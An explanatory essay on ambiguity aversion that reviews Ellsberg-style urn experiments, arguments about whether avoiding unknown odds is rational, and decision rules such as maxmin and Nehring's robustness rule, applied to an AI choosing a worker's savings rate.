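Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested whether people who dislike unknown odds also have trouble with known odds that come in two stages. He showed 142 people at a Canadian university four urns, each holding ten balls, each red or black. For each urn, they picked a colour to bet on and named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. The prize was $2 for 104 people and $20 for the other 38.

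| Urn | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 red and 5 black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown mixture | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| Number of red balls drawn at random from 0 to 10 | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| All red or all black, equally likely | $0.95 | $7.74 |

Every urn except the unknown one gives exactly a one in two chance of winning. To work this out for the last two, a person has to *reduce a compound lottery*, which means multiplying out the chances at each stage. Of the 23 people who priced the three known urns equally, 22 also gave the unknown urn that price. Of the other 119 people, only 6 priced the unknown urn the same as the urn with five balls of each colour.

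Later experiments found a weaker link between ambiguity aversion and poor arithmetic. In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, most people who were neutral about ambiguity failed to reduce compound lotteries. Almost a quarter of the people who did reduce them were not neutral about ambiguity, and all of these came from the more mathematically able part of the sample. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), which tested policymakers as well as students, found that most could reduce compound lotteries with known probabilities if the calculations were simple enough. The link with attitudes to ambiguity was much stronger when people had to supply some of the probabilities themselves. So poor arithmetic probably explains some people's aversion, but not everyone's.

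Estimates of how common the aversion is vary widely. In Halevy's experiment, 114 of the 142 people priced the known and unknown urns differently, but this counts differences in either direction. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, found that a large majority were neutral and only a few averse. Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022), in *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, sorted a broad population sample into people who were nearly neutral, averse, ambiguity seeking or erratic, with 20 to 30 percent in each group. Their 2025 version, *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, used six waves of data and found that these types were stable over time.

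Many experimenters pay people for only one decision, chosen at random, which may hide some of their aversion to ambiguity. *Randomize at your own Risk* points out that someone who bets on an ambiguous event in one decision and against it in another has exactly a one in two chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. A person who dislikes ambiguity could therefore choose as if she didn't mind it. Halevy avoided this problem by paying for every bet.

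Whether people avoid or seek ambiguity also depends on whether they face a gain or a loss, and how likely it is. *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) used bets on stock indices and found that people were averse to ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses, but sought it for unlikely gains and likely losses. *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes* (Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu, 2018) studied very unlikely events. A third of the subjects were close to neutral, and the rest gave rare events too much weight, especially when they considered each event separately. Someone could exploit people who do this by offering them a series of trades that each look attractive but together lose them money.

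An AI that imitated people would therefore be cautious about some gambles and reckless about others. If a large rise in the worker's savings rate had a small, unknown chance of a very good result, the human pattern would count in favour of the rise. It is also unclear how far laboratory attitudes carry over to ordinary life. Trautmann and van de Kuilen's survey of the experiments, *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), reports mixed results on the psychological causes of these attitudes and on their relation to behaviour outside the laboratory.

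### Choosing for other people

A few experiments have asked people to choose for someone else, as an AI assistant does. Virginia Tech's *PPE research group explores other regarding preferences under ambiguity* (2020) describes one with 287 participants, who tended to avoid ambiguity whether the payoff went to themselves or to one other participant.

In *Collective choices under ambiguity*, Levati and colleagues (2017) had people choose between an urn with a 45 percent chance of winning and an urn with an unknown chance. Someone who thought the unknown urn equally likely to win or lose would give up five percentage points in their chance of winning by choosing the known one. People chose alone or in groups of three. In the groups, the decision was made by majority vote, by two randomly chosen members or by one. Most people's attitudes were consistent across their decisions, but responsibility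 for the others tended to make them more averse to ambiguity. For losses, *Ambiguity attitudes in the loss domain* (2018) found no systematic difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for others.

Extra caution on someone else's behalf could be a form of respect, or it could come from fear of blame. These experiments don't distinguish between the two. Only respect would be a reason to build the same caution into an AI.

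### Abandoned plans and refused information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, published the following year as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that Ellsberg's choices are a mistake. They ask whether a person would stand by her choices after seeing where they lead. The choices look harmless when she makes them once, but cause trouble when she learns something partway through.

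Suppose a player wins 10 points if the ball is yellow, and can also bet on red or black. She will hear whether the ball is yellow before she has to bet. If she follows maxmin expected utility, she plans to bet on black, because the lowest expected value of "black or yellow" is 6.67 points, while that of "red or yellow" is only 3.33.

She then hears that the ball is not yellow. If all the other 60 balls are black, the chance of red is now one in three, and if none are, red is certain. The chance of black is therefore between zero and two in three. The lowest expected value is 3.33 for a bet on red and zero for a bet on black, so she abandons her plan and bets on red.

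This can leave her worse off whatever the colour of the ball. Suppose she could have committed to red at the start without losing any points, but gave up 1 point to keep her options open because she meant to choose black. She still ends up with the bet on red, but has 1 point less than if she had committed to it at the start.

If she foresees that she will change her mind, she would rather not hear the news. Listening would lead her to bet on "red or yellow", which is worth 3.33 points under her rule, while not listening lets her bet on black for 6.67. She would therefore give up as much as 3.33 points to avoid free and perfectly accurate information, which goes further than the maximin chooser with the defective ladder, who only ignored the evidence.

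She could instead stick to her plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this leads to another mistake. Suppose the prize on yellow is an extra that she can buy beforehand for 3 points. Under her rule, she should buy it, since 6.67 − 3 is more than the 3.33 she can get from betting on red without it. She plans to bet on black if she buys it and on red if for some reason she can't. Once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, the extra is worthless, so she faces the same choice whether or not she bought it. Yet she bets on black if she has spent the 3 points and on red if she hasn't.

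Some theorists have tried to avoid the problem by adjusting her beliefs to fit the plan. She would have to rule out any urn with fewer than 15 black balls if she had bought the extra, but not if she hadn't. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that she has learned the same thing about the urn in both cases, so her beliefs about it should be the same.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that these choices, if they are mistakes, come from applying a sensible habit in the wrong place. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet often knows more about it or can influence the odds, as with a used car or a horse race. Caution is a good response to such an opponent, but a draw from the experimenter's urn involves no opponent.

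Halevy discusses a related explanation, that the habit comes from situations where the same uncertainty affects several outcomes. Suppose we bet on red in two draws from an urn, replacing the first ball. If the urn has five red and five black balls, we win both times with probability 0.25. If it is equally likely to be all red or all black, we win both times with probability 0.5 and otherwise lose both times. The average winnings are the same, but the results are more spread out. Someone who dislikes that spread might keep avoiding uncertain urns even when there is only one draw.

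Both explanations help to show when an AI should be cautious. If a pension provider supplies the figures and earns more when workers save more, the AI should suspect the figures. But nobody is manipulating whether the worker needs the cash. She knows more about that than the AI does, and the AI is supposed to be on her side, so the natural response to its ignorance is to ask her. The explanation based on repeated draws fits her situation better, because an AI that explains her behaviour wrongly makes the same mistake every month. But if the benefits add up over the year, an expected-value calculation already includes the repeated mistakes.

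### Replies to the charge of irrationality

The case against ambiguity aversion is strong for an AI that will make decisions over many years, but it has limits. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly set aside minimax regret and theories in which a person may have no preference between two options. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* replies that many of their main arguments don't apply to several newer models of ambiguity. In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that the standard method doesn't tell us what makes beliefs reasonable. A developer faces this difficulty with q, the probability of the preference explanation, because showing that an AI with a single probability would be consistent doesn't show which probability to give it.

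The evidence on whether people stand by these choices is thin. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite an experiment on a different error, in which people judge an event less likely than one of its own special cases. People made this error much less often after consulting one another. Charness and colleagues found that discussion did not change attitudes to ambiguity when nobody had an incentive to persuade the others. This suggests that ambiguity aversion may be harder to talk people out of than an ordinary mistake, although few of the subjects in that study were averse to ambiguity before the discussion.

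*Can free evidence be bad?*, by Bradley and Steele, looks for a rule that allows a range of probabilities but never requires anyone to refuse free information. To adapt one of their examples to the worker, suppose a good study has shown that q is 0.5 for workers like her. Her file also contains a code, A or B, and half of such workers have each code. The AI doesn't know what the codes mean. Code A might mark everyone who needs the cash, everyone who doesn't, or any mixture of the two.

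Without looking at the code, the AI can make either rise, and both are worth 6 on average. If it looks, it will find either A or B, and in both cases q widens from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. An AI using maxmin expected utility would then leave her rate unchanged, because that guarantees at least 4. Before looking, leaving the rate unchanged is worth only 5 on average, so the AI would give up as much as 1 point to avoid looking. Allowing it to choose by lottery lowers this to 0.75. An AI that used a single probability and had no idea what the code meant would look, keep q at 0.5, and still make either rise.

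Bradley and Steele recommend a more permissive rule, which rejects an action only if some other action has a higher expected value under every probability in the range. They prove that an AI using this rule is always allowed to look at free evidence. It may sometimes also be allowed to refuse, even when refusing means giving something up, but it never has to. They argue that no plausible rule for ranges of probabilities can improve on this by never permitting refusal.

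However, the rule often gives no answer. If q could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, it allows all three actions in the worker's table. It protects the AI from a bad reason to avoid evidence, but a developer still needs some way to pick an action.

### Robustness instead of avoidance

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that theories of ambiguity aversion have not shown it to be rational. He still thinks that someone without reliable probabilities should not invent them, and should instead aim for *robustness*, which means choosing an action that has good support from all the reasonable probabilities, without arbitrarily favouring one of them.

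He illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager in which many jealous gods each demand exclusive worship. If one of them exists, following the right faith is worth 9, following a wrong one −11 and following none −10. If no god exists, any faith is worth −1 and a secular life 0. With 25 faiths and no reason to favour any of them, picking one at random is worth −10.2 on average if a god exists, so a secular life is better whether or not one does. A believer who considers only one faith may miss this, tempted by the 9.

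Choosing a particular faith for something like the colour of the priests' robes is as arbitrary as drawing lots. Nehring concludes that the robust choice is the secular life. This argument would not apply if only one faith were available, so robust choice depends on which options are available.

Nehring has also proposed a definite rule, though he suspects it is too simple. The first step is to exclude any actions that the permissive rule would reject. The expected values of the rest are then rescaled at each end of the probability range, so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The rule selects the action or lottery whose lowest score is highest. For the worker, with q between 0.3 and 0.7, the figures are as follows.

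| Action | Expected value, q = 0.3 | Score | Expected value, q = 0.7 | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave the rate | 4.6 | 0 | 5.4 | 1 |
| Raise it a little | 7.2 | 0.68 | 4.8 | 0.67 |
| Raise it a lot | 8.4 | 1 | 3.6 | 0 |

Under Nehring's rule, the AI chooses the compromise, a small rise, with a probability of about 0.98 and otherwise leaves the rate alone. Under maxmin expected utility, the probability of leaving the rate alone was 0.75. That makes the lottery worth the same under both explanations, which suits a chooser who wants to escape ambiguity. Nehring's rule gives more weight to how much could be gained at each end of the range.

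Doubling the whole decision table, or adding the same number to every value in its preference column, doesn't change these scores. Doubling only the preference column does, because the expected values combine it with the mistake column. The small rise would then score 0.85 at q = 0.3 instead of 0.68. It is more worrying that the results depend on which options are available. If the small rise were unavailable, the AI would toss a fair coin between leaving the rate alone and raising it a lot.

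Nehring defends this dependence by distinguishing how good an action is from how well we can justify choosing it from a particular list. This defence is reasonable for the choice of a secular life, where the other faiths show why picking one would be arbitrary. It is less convincing for the worker, who has to live on what is left of her pay and gains nothing from the AI being even-handed.

### Whose attitude should count?

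Even if ambiguity aversion is reasonable, it is unclear whether an AI should follow the worker's attitude to ambiguity or one its developer chose. When the AI picks an investment fund for her, her attitude seems relevant. She may prefer a fund with a long record to one whose prospects nobody can estimate, much as she may prefer a steady return to a volatile one.

Choosing her savings rate is different, because the AI is uncertain about the worker herself. She knows whether she needs the cash, so she faces no unknown odds. So her attitude to bets on urns is a poor guide to how the AI should handle its own ignorance. She might dislike an assistant acting on a guess about what she wants, but that is a view about what she has authorised, and the AI can ask her about it. The earlier defence of caution, that the worker can check the limit on her loss, doesn't depend on anyone's dislike of ambiguity.

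If ambiguity is in itself bad for people, there is also a problem for an employer choosing for a whole workforce, who can't always be both impartial and responsive to what is good for each worker. Suppose one of two workers will receive 10 points and the other nothing. The employer can decide who gets the points by tossing a fair coin or by drawing from an urn with an unknown mixture of two colours. If ambiguity is bad for the workers, the coin is better for each of them. But one worker gets 10 points and the other gets nothing under either method, so an impartial employer has no reason to prefer the coin.

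In *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, Bradley (2022) proves from weak conditions of rationality and benevolence that an impartial evaluator must be neutral about uncertainty, and that people cannot differ in how uncertainty affects what is good for them. Bradley presents this as a dilemma, since one could reject the conditions rather than accept these conclusions. The result is still awkward for a developer who wants an AI to be cautious on behalf of a large population on the grounds that its members dislike ambiguity.

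The worker's aversion to ambiguity may itself be a preference or a mistake. She may value known odds, or she may be failing to combine the probabilities of a gamble's stages or treating a draw from an urn as if an opponent controlled it. Like the explanations of her savings rate, these explanations can predict the same choices but imply different ways to help her.

Halevy's prices give an idea of how much this can matter. Suppose an AI must choose between $8 in cash and a $20 bet on the unknown urn, on behalf of someone whose prices match the averages. If her aversion is a mistake, we might value the bet at $8.37, the price she puts on the urn with known odds. If it is a preference, the bet is worth $6.66. With a weight of ψ on treating it as a preference, the bet is worth

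8.37 − 1.71ψ

so the AI should take the bet if ψ is below about 0.22. Her prices can't tell the AI what ψ is. If the developer responds by using the worst case over a range of ψ, the AI turns down the bet whenever the range extends above 0.22. The developer has then used ambiguity aversion to decide whether to respect ambiguity aversion.

Teaching her to reduce compound lotteries might help show whether her aversion is a mistake. If the aversion disappeared, that would be some evidence that it was, although she might only have adopted the teacher's view. If it remained, as it did for some of the mathematically able people in the later experiments, the case for respecting it would be stronger.

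Most of the evidence also concerns uncertainty about urns or markets rather than about the reasons for a person's behaviour. *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments*, for example, measured investors' attitudes to ambiguity about a familiar company's shares, a local and a foreign stock index, and a cryptocurrency. Even in the experiments on choosing for others, the unknown was the chance of winning a prize, and everyone could assume the other person wanted to win.

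Few experiments seem to have studied cases where the unknown is what another person wants. Experimenters could ask people whether to change a stranger's savings rate from 3 percent. They would tell one group that 40 in 100 similar workers want to keep that rate, and tell a second group only that some do. If the second group left the rate alone more often, that would show ambiguity aversion about another person's wishes. To judge whether the aversion was reasonable, the experimenters would still have to decide what the stranger really wanted.
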